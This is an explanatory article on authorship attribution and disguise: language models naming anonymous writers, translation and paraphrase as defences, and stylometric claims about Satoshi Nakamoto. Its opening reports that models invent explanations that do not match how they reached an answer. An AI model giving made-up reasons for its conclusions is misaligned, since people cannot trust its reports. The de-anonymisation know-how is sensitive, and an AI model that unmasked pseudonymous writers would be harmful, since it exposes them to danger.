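Piper found the models' reasons for naming her "often absolute nonsense". Claude linked the film review to her by claiming that the film was a favourite of effective altruists. She has ties to that movement but doubts the claim. ChatGPT claimed that her college application essay showed signs of someone who would go on to explain complex policy. She thinks the models respond to small features of the prose that they can't describe, then invent deductions to fit the answer.

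Desai and colleagues found that most of the factual claims in such explanations were true. Gemini 4 Argon, with access to web search, checked 5,477 claims that four models had made about ICML reviews and found support for 95% of them. Argon was one of the four models, so the check was not independent. Most of the clues concerned the review itself and contained nothing that a web search could check.

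A true statement in a model's explanation may still have played no part in its answer. The clearest evidence of this comes from another part of the study, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when it judged the same documents twice. But DeepSeek's model switched 29 of its verdicts on the ideas from human to AI.

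Explanations are also less stable about the deciding factor than about the clues cited. When Opus 5.5 and Argon judged the same text, the clues they cited overlapped by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their choices of the deciding factor overlapped by only 0.67. When the researchers compared Opus 5.5's repeated answers with each other, the overlap on the deciding factor was only 0.73.

Asking a model for its reasons can still be useful. GPT-6.1 Sol was over ten percentage points better at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose when it had to list its observations. In the ICML test, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation discussed technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it discussed the layout of the review. A model's stated reasons can therefore help readers judge whether its answer is likely to be right, even if they don't show how the model reached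 it.

The explanation Buterin endorsed, about his habits of reasoning, resembles the explanations that accompanied correct answers in the ICML test. That makes it somewhat more credible than a comment about formatting, but it doesn't establish that the model identified him by those habits.

### How Buterin's case compares

Buterin's large public record helped the searchers in his challenge, and so did the hidden text's subject, which belongs to the same field as his public work, unlike Piper's film review. One of Mills's readers, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing in print, reported that Claude couldn't recognise their travel writing. The EIP-7503 rewrite also cites a paper that Buterin co-wrote. In public reviews with this kind of clue, the success rate was 80%. The clue is probably weaker here, since other Ethereum specialists might well cite the same paper.

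Other conditions made his text harder to recognise. It has only about 550 words of new explanatory prose. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although Piper's results show that a short passage can be enough. Other people wrote much of the page, and the author line lists their names. A model would probably repeat those names unless the searcher removed them. Buterin had also written in Chinese and edited a translation. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced accuracy without eliminating it, but they did not test translation.

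Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, four months after Wang's answer, and correctly attributed nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. The study's best figures therefore probably overstate what models could do in July.

The largest difference is that Wang was looking for a text rather than an author. A searcher could find a text this way by asking a model who wrote each of 2,000 Ethereum documents and keeping those it attributed to Buterin. At Fable 5.2's rate of confident mistakes, this would produce about six confident wrong names, few enough to check by hand. But if models tend to name the best-known writer in a field, most of those mistakes would name Buterin.

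## Disguising one's writing by translation and paraphrase

Buterin took precautions against people comparing the EIP-7503 rewrite with his other work. After the challenge, he explained that he had written the text in Chinese, translated it into English with Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5, and "manually fixed all the bugs in the translation". He ran the model locally, so no online translation service received a draft that might identify him.

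### What each step removed

Most attempts to disguise a text start from a finished draft, and some of the author's wording can survive the changes. Buterin wrote first in Chinese, so there was no English draft whose wording could carry over. Because Chinese isn't his first language, he probably had fewer set phrases to draw on and wrote more plainly than usual.

Qwen then chose the English words, including whether to use "but" or "however", supplied the articles and replaced Chinese idioms. This would have disrupted most of what Burrows's Delta counts. It is less certain that it disrupted sentence rhythm, because translation software often keeps the original sentence breaks, so an author who likes long sentences may still end up with them.

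Buterin risked putting his own style back into the text when he corrected the translation by hand. Replacing a few wrong technical terms would add very little of his style, but smoothing awkward sentences could restore a good deal of it. He hasn't said how much he changed.

Some features survive all these steps. The expression "2\*\*80", in Python notation, looks the same in Chinese and English. A competent translator also keeps the order of the argument, the example of sending money to a friend, the comparison with Bitcoin mining, and design preferences such as capping deposits to limit an attacker's profit. Buterin himself concluded that his strategy "only covered prose".

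Even so, the disguise may have kept the confidence of Franklyn Wang's system down to about 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose undisguised English prose would have supplied independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, a number invented for this example. The odds would then have been 10 to 4, or 71%. The example illustrates how a disguise can remove most of the evidence and still leave enough for a correct guess.

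### When changing the prose was enough

Disguising the prose would have been a good defence against the authorship recognition methods of 15 years earlier. In 2009 Brennan and Greenstadt reported in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* that untrained volunteers could reduce the accuracy of three methods to that of random guessing by changing how they wrote. When the volunteers imitated another author, the methods attributed the text to that author 68% to 91% of the time.

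In a later, larger experiment, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (*Adversarial Stylometry*, 2012) recruited 45 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each submitted about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an excerpt from *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

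The researchers tested three programs. The simplest used nine measurements, such as average sentence length. Another used writers' choices among synonyms. The strongest used 557 features, 403 of them function words, and picked the right author out of 40 more than 80% of the time when people wrote normally. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that this program's precision fell below 10% when people hid their style and below 5% when they imitated McCarthy. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

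Small changes to a text can alter the result when a program identifies its author by counting words. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work on the *Federalist Papers* in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift a program's answer from Madison to Hamilton. But that work altered only the numbers the program received, so nobody had to rewrite the essays in a way that still made sense.

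Imitation can also harm the person imitated, who may get the blame for the text. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) treats it as an attack on that person. In the 2012 experiment, up to 67% of the imitations passed as McCarthy's work, depending on the program. This probably wouldn't have harmed McCarthy, but it could harm a colleague or a political opponent who was imitated.

Machine translation was much less effective at disguising writing in 2012. Brennan and colleagues used Google's and Microsoft's services to translate English passages into German, Japanese or both, then back into English. The accuracy of authorship identification fell only slightly, and the translations often changed the meaning. The researchers concluded that people should disguise their writing by hand. Whonix, a project that develops an operating system for anonymous internet use, still gives that advice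 in its guide *Stylometry*.

Early evidence suggested that a disguise could fail against a different program. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology*, a package called JGAAP identified five of six deceptive passages from the researchers' collection. Six passages are too few to establish a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. But a writer can't know which program an investigator will use.

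### The missing control group

The 2012 study overstated how much the disguises achieved. The program's accuracy of over 80% came from splitting people's old writing into passages and testing it on some of them. Passages from the same document share a subject, which makes them easier to match. A new essay about a neighbourhood would have been harder to attribute even if its author hadn't tried to disguise it.

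Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) measured this effect in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. In 2019, they collected new neighbourhood essays from 65 people, randomly assigning 21 to write normally, 27 to hide their style and 17 to imitate McCarthy. They also put the 21 normal essays through Google Translate. The table shows how often the strongest of the 2012 programs found the right author.

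| Essay | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 37% | 30% |
| Translated through German and Japanese | 29% | 24% |
| Translated through German | 27% | 23% |
| Translated through Japanese | 24% | 20% |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 22% | not tested |
| Style hidden by hand | 14% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 5% |

With ten candidates, the program identified the right author only 37% of the time even without a disguise, so the change of subject and occasion explains much of the drop in accuracy reported in 2012. Disguising one's style by hand still made identification considerably harder, and translation through Japanese worked nearly as well as imitating another writer. Google had switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and these produce more natural translations than the statistical systems that Brennan and colleagues tested.

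These percentages are based on few people. With 20 candidates, 30% is about six of the 21 undisguised essays, and 20% is about four. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random sets of candidates, which makes the figures look precise, but they reused the same small group of writers in every set.

The translations mostly kept their meaning but occasionally garbled it badly. One participant described a woman from a town where the grocery store was five minutes' walk from her house. After passing through German and Japanese, the sentence began "She came from her house 5 minutes from her house". Translation could also preserve clues to the writer's identity, such as the misspelling "optomistic", which came back from German unchanged. Nobody corrected these translations, but Buterin could check his against what he had meant to say, which makes machine translation safer for a technical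 text.

### Rewriting with language models

Language models can now rewrite a text without translating it, and the writer can tell them what to hide. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a small model five samples of a person's writing and asked it to describe the person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then used this description to rewrite the person's other texts without those habits.

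The method was tested on blog posts by ten people and online reviews by nine. The table shows how well a program trained on the original texts could identify the writers after the texts were disguised, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Similarity compares numerical summaries of the original and disguised texts' meaning, and an identical text scores 1.

| Version | Blogs, F1 | Blogs, similarity | Reviews, F1 | Reviews, similarity |
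|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 1.00 | 77 | 1.00 |
| Plain paraphrase | 37 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.79 |
| Rewrite using the profile, Llama model | 26 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.71 |
| Rewrite using the profile, MiniCPM model | 49 | 0.82 | 48 | 0.89 |

In both collections, the versions that stayed closest to the original were the easiest to attribute. Random guessing would score roughly 10, so even the best rewrites left some evidence of the author. Khan and colleagues suspect that the program was also using the content. When they retrained it on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 21 to 35, so an investigator who knows which disguise a writer used has an advantage.

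A similarity score doesn't show what a rewrite has lost. One blogger mentioned an interesting article on "human stupidity", and the rewrite changed this to "human behavior patterns", which keeps the general subject but loses the joke or insult. More drastic methods lose far more. One that adds random noise to word choice cut the F1 score for blogs to 7, but its output was close to unreadable.

Disguise is harder for writers who publish often. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, point out that most tools disguise each text separately, while an investigator can study all the texts from an account together. They cite an experiment with ordinary Reddit comments in which a program's top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16. Their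 own method produces several versions of each text and chooses them as a group, so that one half of a person's collection looks less like the other half and more like other people's writing. This made accounts harder to link than earlier tools did, and the advantage held as the number of texts grew.

The tests above all used programs built to compare writing samples. Desai and colleagues, in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested rewriting against models that read a single text and name its author from memory. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the style harder to identify while preserving the content and meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon who the author was. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the two rewrites. The confidential reviews in the table are the 398 that six researchers contributed, not the ICML ones.

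| Collection | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting protected the confidential reviews most, though that result depends on only six people, and it protected stories and papers least. Opus 5.5 named an author of 41 of the 118 original papers and about 37 of the rewritten ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording a paper leaves its research question, methods and citations in place, and any of these may point to its authors. The EIP-7503 rewrite is more like a paper than a Reddit comment.

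Rewriting protects well-known writers even less. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the people who wrote 34 of the stories. It identified the writer in 32 of these cases from the original text and in 27 or 28 after rewriting. These figures may be a better guide than the averages for somebody as well known as Buterin.

A more thorough use of AI might hide an author better. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of public reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written and 45% of those labelled human. But some reviewers who used AI may have let it supply the opinions as well as the wording, and they are different people from those who wrote unaided. The comparison therefore can't show how identifiable a person would be if an AI reworded their own argument.

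The study's abstract calls defences "limited", and the weakness of rewriting is only one reason. Models also rarely refuse to name an author when programmers query them directly, and deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Desai and colleagues warned Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and suggest that companies train models to refuse more often.

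Sending a draft to an online model gives the company that runs it a copy of the undisguised text. Whonix therefore recommends using a model on the user's own computer, but one of its developers found that the faster local models wrote too poorly and the better ones were too slow, with one taking 30 minutes to answer "hi". Buterin's experience suggests that a local model can be good enough for translation if the author can correct its mistakes.

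A disguise also has to work against tools that don't exist yet. Buterin published his text in December 2024, and the people looking for it in June 2026 had newer models. Posting a better-disguised version later wouldn't have removed the original, because GitHub keeps old versions.

### Disguising the reasoning

An author can change some habits of explanation without changing how the proposed system works. For example, the EIP-7503 rewrite could have used different numbers to explain leftover change, or given the cost of a collision in dollars instead of comparing it with Bitcoin mining. It could also have written powers as "2^80" or discussed attacks before benefits.

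To disguise their writing, authors have to know which of their habits are distinctive. They may notice that they overuse a phrase, but their way of justifying a design can feel to them like the correct way. Khan and colleagues' profiles wouldn't help much, since they cover only sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss subtler rhetorical patterns.

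Other habits are part of the text's content. Buterin argues in the rewrite that an attack requiring 2^92 hashes is an acceptable risk because it wouldn't be profitable. Removing this argument would require another reason to accept the risk, or a design that makes the attack infeasible. Making the privacy-pool check optional might also hide the author better, but it would change what is being proposed.

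This is less of a problem in a casual comment, where a Reddit user can leave out an unusual example or make a weaker argument without defeating the comment's purpose. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success by over a third for comments but by only about a tenth for papers. The comments and papers also differ in length and citations, so this gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

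A specification also leaves less room for paraphrase. Replacing "must" with "should" can turn a requirement into a recommendation, and two programs that follow the text differently may stop working together. Technical terms rarely have exact synonyms, and one wrong word can describe a different kind of cryptography, as in the rewrite's "transparent setup", where the author probably meant "universal".

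Developers might give a short proposal from Buterin the benefit of the doubt, but an unknown author has to persuade them with arguments. Shortening the "Rationale" section to hide the author's thinking would therefore make the proposal less likely to succeed.

As a compromise, an author could give a language model a bare list of design decisions and let it write the rationale. The examples and the order of the argument would come from the model, but the decisions would still be the author's. The author would also have to check that the model's reasons were sound. Another person could write the rationale instead, but would then know who the author was. The rewriting experiments kept the original arguments, so they don't show how much protection either approach would give.

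### Hiding the account

Many privacy tools hide where a message came from but don't change its text. Brennan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary employee, Alice, who hides her internet address and publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at her company. Her boss then collects 6,500 words by each of his 100 employees and compares their writing with the letter. The researchers thought he could identify her with over 90% probability. The control group in the later experiment suggests that this estimate is too high, since the same kind of program was right only 30% of the time with 20 candidates. But the boss could also use the letter's content, such as which incidents the writer had witnessed.

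On 19 July 2026, about two weeks after he confirmed Franklyn Wang's answer, Buterin released a tool for hiding the account behind a post. The Block's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin 'vibe-codes' anonymous billboard demo with onchain moderation* (2026) describes it as an anonymous message board on Aztec, a network built on top of Ethereum. A user deposits ether on Ethereum, posts messages on Aztec and later withdraws the money. The public record of a post contains no sender address and no link to the deposit.

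The deposit limits spam without requiring a name. A deposit of 0.001 ether allows one post an hour, and 0.01 ether allows ten. A censor can flag a post as "immoral", which hides it from the default feed and makes its author wait longer before posting again. A language model can do the flagging for the censor by checking each post against a published policy. The Block reports that the project includes 70 computer-checked theorems about properties such as privacy and the safety of deposits, although the code is still early and incomplete.

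Those theorems are about the software and don't cover what people write. The text of each post is public, so anyone can paste it into a model and ask who wrote it. A user who posted an analysis of Ethereum's deposit limits, with a favourite example and a characteristic estimate of an attacker's profit, would give readers much the same clues as the EIP-7503 rewrite did.

The board could still make writing analysis harder indirectly, by hiding which posts came from the same person. On Reddit, a username links a person's comments, and in the experiment cited by Ma and colleagues, identification was much easier with 16 comments than with one. Without a public sender address, an investigator would have to work out those links from the writing itself.

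## Stylometry and the unconfirmed identity of Satoshi Nakamoto

Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of whoever created the cryptocurrency Bitcoin. Nakamoto published a nine-page paper describing it on 31 October 2008, launched the network the following January and withdrew from the project in April 2011. People have since proposed more than 100 names, according to the New York Times investigation *My quest to solve bitcoin’s great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026), but nobody has confirmed any of them.

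Nakamoto could confirm their identity by moving some of the earliest bitcoins, which requires a private key. Other people have no equivalent way to prove they aren't Nakamoto, because the real Nakamoto could also refuse to move the coins.

### The 2023 attempt with GPT-4

According to press reports on Buterin's challenge, Wang had first tried to identify Nakamoto. In 2023 he and the entrepreneur Vladimir Novakovski used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare Nakamoto's style with cryptography research, but they reached no high-confidence result. Better models may not fully explain Wang's success in Buterin's challenge three years later, because the two searches differed in almost every other way too.

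| | Nakamoto, 2023 | Buterin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Unknown |
| Known at the start | The texts | The author |
| Material searched | Cryptography research | 27 documents |
| Pseudonymous writing | A paper, forum posts and emails | About 550 words of new explanatory prose |
| Writing under the real name | Unknown amount | Millions of words |
| Person able to confirm the answer | Nakamoto, who is silent | Buterin, who did |

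Wang could measure how much the model mattered by running GPT-4 on the documents from Buterin's challenge, because the answer is now known. Running a 2026 model on Nakamoto's writing would be much less informative, because nobody could check the result. The model would also have been trained on years of articles arguing for particular candidates, and might name one of them without using any evidence from the prose.

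GPT-4's lack of confidence may have been warranted. If Nakamoto never published cryptography research under a real name, there was no correct match to find.

### A ranking of 12,739 authors

In April 2024 Bas van Dorst released "Where is Satoshi?", a comparison of Nakamoto's writing with posts by more than 75,000 people on cryptography mailing lists. According to Bitcoin Institute, an online archive, the data include 81,500 words by Nakamoto and mailing-list posts from 1992 to 2000. Van Dorst published all the scores but wouldn't name any suspects, because he was "not 100% sure".

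In 2026 the archive looked up five well-known candidates in van Dorst's data. Bitcoin Institute's *Five top contenders in a pool of 12,739* covers only authors with enough text for a usable score. It ranks them by their similarity to Nakamoto using Burrows's Delta, which compares how often writers use common words. The highest-ranked of the five came 595th.

A place in the top 4.7% is weak evidence in a pool of 12,739 authors. Even if Nakamoto's own mailing-list posts were certain to rank that high, the likelihood ratio for an author who does would be 1 / 0.047, or about 21. If all the authors were equally likely at the start, this author's odds would rise from 1:12,738 to about 1:600. Even a resemblance that only one author in 1,000 would show by chance should turn up about 13 times in the pool.

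Other evidence could make a well-known candidate more likely than the rest from the start, but the ranking hardly helps to choose between the candidates. The three highest-ranked of the five are in the top 4.7%, 6.9% and 7.9% of the pool. Under the same generous assumption for each, their likelihood ratios are about 21, 15 and 13, so the ranking raises the odds of the first over the third by a factor of only about 1.7.

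The names at the top of the ranking suggest that the measure worked badly on these data. The 20 closest authors include Italian and Spanish e-commerce accounts, disposable email addresses and anonymous remailers, which forward messages from many people after removing identifying details. Nearly all the scores lie between 0.141 and 0.146, so tiny differences determine the order. One of the five candidates appears under two email addresses, which rank 1,003rd and 1,092nd, so 88 other authors rank between two samples of the same person's writing.

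A researcher could test the ranking without knowing who Nakamoto is by building the profile from Nakamoto's forum posts alone, then adding Nakamoto's emails to the pool as if they were another author's. If the emails came first, a rank of 595th would count heavily against a candidate, but if they came 500th, the ranking would reveal little about anyone. Even this test would be too easy, because the emails and forum posts both discuss Bitcoin, while the mailing-list posts predate it by years.

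### The New York Times investigation

In April 2026 the newspaper's reporter John Carreyrou concluded that Nakamoto was Adam Back, a British cryptographer, who denies it. Back invented Hashcash, a puzzle-solving system that Nakamoto adapted for Bitcoin. He also belonged to the Cypherpunks, a group formed in the early 1990s to use cryptography to protect people from surveillance. Carreyrou and Freedman rely on much more than writing style, including Back's early proposals for electronic cash and his silence when Bitcoin appeared. Carreyrou acknowledges that he has no definitive proof.

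Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist who had helped the newspaper identify two people behind the QAnon conspiracy movement, did the investigation's first formal style analysis. He compared the Bitcoin paper with academic writing by 12 suspects. Back was the closest match, but the late programmer Hal Finney was almost as close. When Cafiero then calculated the distance between texts another way, other candidates matched more closely than Back. Cafiero considered both results inconclusive.

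Finney's score is a useful check on the method because Carreyrou rules him out on other grounds. Photographs show Finney running a ten-mile race in April 2009 while Nakamoto was sending emails. He also died in 2014, a year before Nakamoto's last message, although many people doubt that message is genuine. If Finney wasn't Nakamoto, the wrong person got almost the best score on the list, so a similar score is weak evidence that anyone else is Nakamoto.

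Carreyrou attributed the failure to disguised writing. Cafiero had told him that someone who understood stylometry could easily change their style. So Carreyrou turned to spelling, grammar and rare terms, and searched three mailing lists with Dylan Freedman, a journalist on the newspaper's AI team.

More than 34,000 people had posted to the lists before Nakamoto's paper appeared. The journalists narrowed these to the 1,615 with at least ten posts, then to the 620 of those who had discussed digital money. With an AI model's help, they found 325 hyphenation errors in Nakamoto's writing. Back shared 67 of them, and the next closest person shared 38.

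That gap is the strongest stylistic evidence in the article, but part of it may reflect how much Back wrote. The 620 people wrote 134,308 posts, an average of 217 each, and Carreyrou read more than 1,000 by Back. If everyone made a particular error in one post out of 500, it would appear at least once in 35% of archives with 217 posts and in 86% of archives with 1,000. Back made this objection himself, according to Bitcoin Institute (2026).

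In a separate comparison of words without synonyms, mostly technical terms, Back shared the most with Nakamoto, 521, even though the people just behind him had written many more posts, so the number of posts doesn't explain everything. Carreyrou and Freedman don't give the runner-up's number of posts for the hyphenation test, so readers can't compare post counts there.

A count of shared errors also leaves out the differences between two writers. Carreyrou describes Back's posts as rambling and full of typos, and Nakamoto's as crisp and mostly free of them. Deliberate disguise could explain this, but if every similarity supports the identification and disguise explains every difference, nothing in the texts could count against it.

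The last style test was partly circular. Carreyrou had read Back's and Nakamoto's writing closely and noted habits they shared, such as putting two spaces between sentences. He and Freedman then used habits of this kind to eliminate people from the 620 until only Back remained, but a filter made from habits that Back and Nakamoto share can't eliminate Back. The journalists could test how much the result means by building similar filters around other prolific posters and counting how many leave only the person they were built around.

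The rare terms may also be weak evidence that Back is Nakamoto. Only eight people on two of the lists had hyphenated "proof-of-work" as a noun before Nakamoto did, and only four had mentioned an obscure online currency called WebMoney. Back was the only person in both groups. An overlap would be very unlikely if the groups were drawn at random from 34,000 people, but both probably consisted of people who often wrote about electronic payments. If there were 30 such people, groups of eight and four drawn at random from them would share about one member on average.

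### Replies and objections

Back wrote on X that he was not Satoshi and that investigators kept finding connections because he had worked on cryptography and electronic cash since about 1992 (Quartz, 2026). According to Bitcoin Institute, he also told Yahoo Finance that the investigation was "inherently selecting people who are interested in similar things", who would naturally sound alike. The WebMoney example is open to this objection.

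Back had already produced emails that Nakamoto sent him in August 2008, as evidence in a London court case. Carreyrou suspects that Back wrote them to himself as a cover story. Carreyrou asked for the metadata, which might have shown where the emails came from, but Back didn't supply it. The emails therefore don't rule Back out as Nakamoto, though Carreyrou's suspicion isn't evidence that Back faked them.

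The security specialist Bruce Schneier found the article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing". In a comment on Schneier (2026), *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, Vesselin Bontchev objected that the newspaper had compared only prose, and that Nakamoto's and Back's programming styles were very different. Bitcoin's original software is public, as is code by several of the suspects, so programming style can be compared too.

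Comparing code has not settled Nakamoto's identity either. In *MAybe he's Adam Back, maybe not*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Callas (2026) reports another researcher's view that Back writes the programming language C++ like someone who learned it late, while Bitcoin's code resembles a Windows programmer's. Callas adds that other knowledgeable people disagree, and thinks Nakamoto disguised both the prose and the code. If so, differences in code are as hard to interpret as similarities in prose.

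Disguising a text's authorship can also direct suspicion at the wrong people. In *StegoStylo*, Dilworth (2026) altered a text by the Cypherpunk Eric Hughes and tested it with a program that uses the General Impostors method. The program ranked two other Cypherpunks as the most likely authors and Hughes as the least likely.

Earlier studies of Nakamoto's style favoured a different man from Back, and some commentators were just as sure of him. Roberts (2018) gave an article about him the title *Is There Any Doubt This Man Created Bitcoin?*

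Style analysis may be more useful for rejecting a claim of authorship than for confirming one. After news reports linked Craig Wright to Bitcoin's creation, the firm Juola & Associates compared his writing with Nakamoto's and concluded that he was highly unlikely to be Bitcoin's founder, according to International Business Times' *Craig Wright Is Not Bitcoin Creator Satoshi Nakamoto*. Wright later faced a lawsuit in London for falsely claiming to be Nakamoto. An analyst can reject a candidate this way without having anything the real author wrote under their own name, although a good disguise could make the real author look like a poor match too.

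### When the author is not in the pool

Choosing the closest candidate works only if the true author is among the candidates. Van Dorst's mailing lists end in 2000, so they leave out anyone who started posting in the eight years before Bitcoin. The newspaper's pool runs up to the day before Nakamoto's paper appeared, but it excludes people who only read the lists. Its two filters also removed about 98% of those who posted. Someone planning to publish under a pseudonym might well have posted fewer than ten times.

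The cryptographer Wei Dai, whose work Nakamoto cited, has argued that Nakamoto was "not previously active" in this community, according to Bitcoin Institute. If he is right, neither pool is likely to contain much, if any, of Nakamoto's earlier writing.

As in the search for Buterin's document, gaps in the pool limit how much any match can show. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pool includes Nakamoto and, assuming it does, a style test gives one member a 90% chance of being Nakamoto. That candidate's overall chance is then 54%.

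Language models don't need a list of candidates, but they have a similar limitation. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Opus 5.5 almost never identified writers it rated as unknown. If Nakamoto published little under a real name, a model might have no other writing to compare with the pseudonymous texts. It could still name a famous cryptographer when asked for its best guess.

### The people named

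Newsweek claimed in 2014 that Bitcoin's inventor was Dorian Nakamoto, a 64-year-old man living near Los Angeles. In 2024 an HBO documentary identified a Canadian software developer as the inventor, which Fortune (2026) calls "dramatically wrong". The developer later showed Wired photographs of himself skiing and caving at times when Satoshi Nakamoto was posting online, evidence that few people would have for messages written 15 years earlier.

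Naming the wrong person could put them in physical danger, because many people believe that Nakamoto controls about 1.1 million bitcoins. CryptoSlate's *Back to Back* put the coins' value at $78 billion when the newspaper named Back, and reported critics' fears that the article would make him a target for kidnappers. Someone who isn't Nakamoto couldn't hand over the keys to those coins, but Ray Dillinger, who had corresponded with Nakamoto, warned in a comment below Schneier's post that criminals could break into a suspect's home and demand the keys at gunpoint.

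Dillinger deleted most of Nakamoto's emails and waited ten years before releasing the one he had kept, because he expected people to search its headers and writing style for clues.
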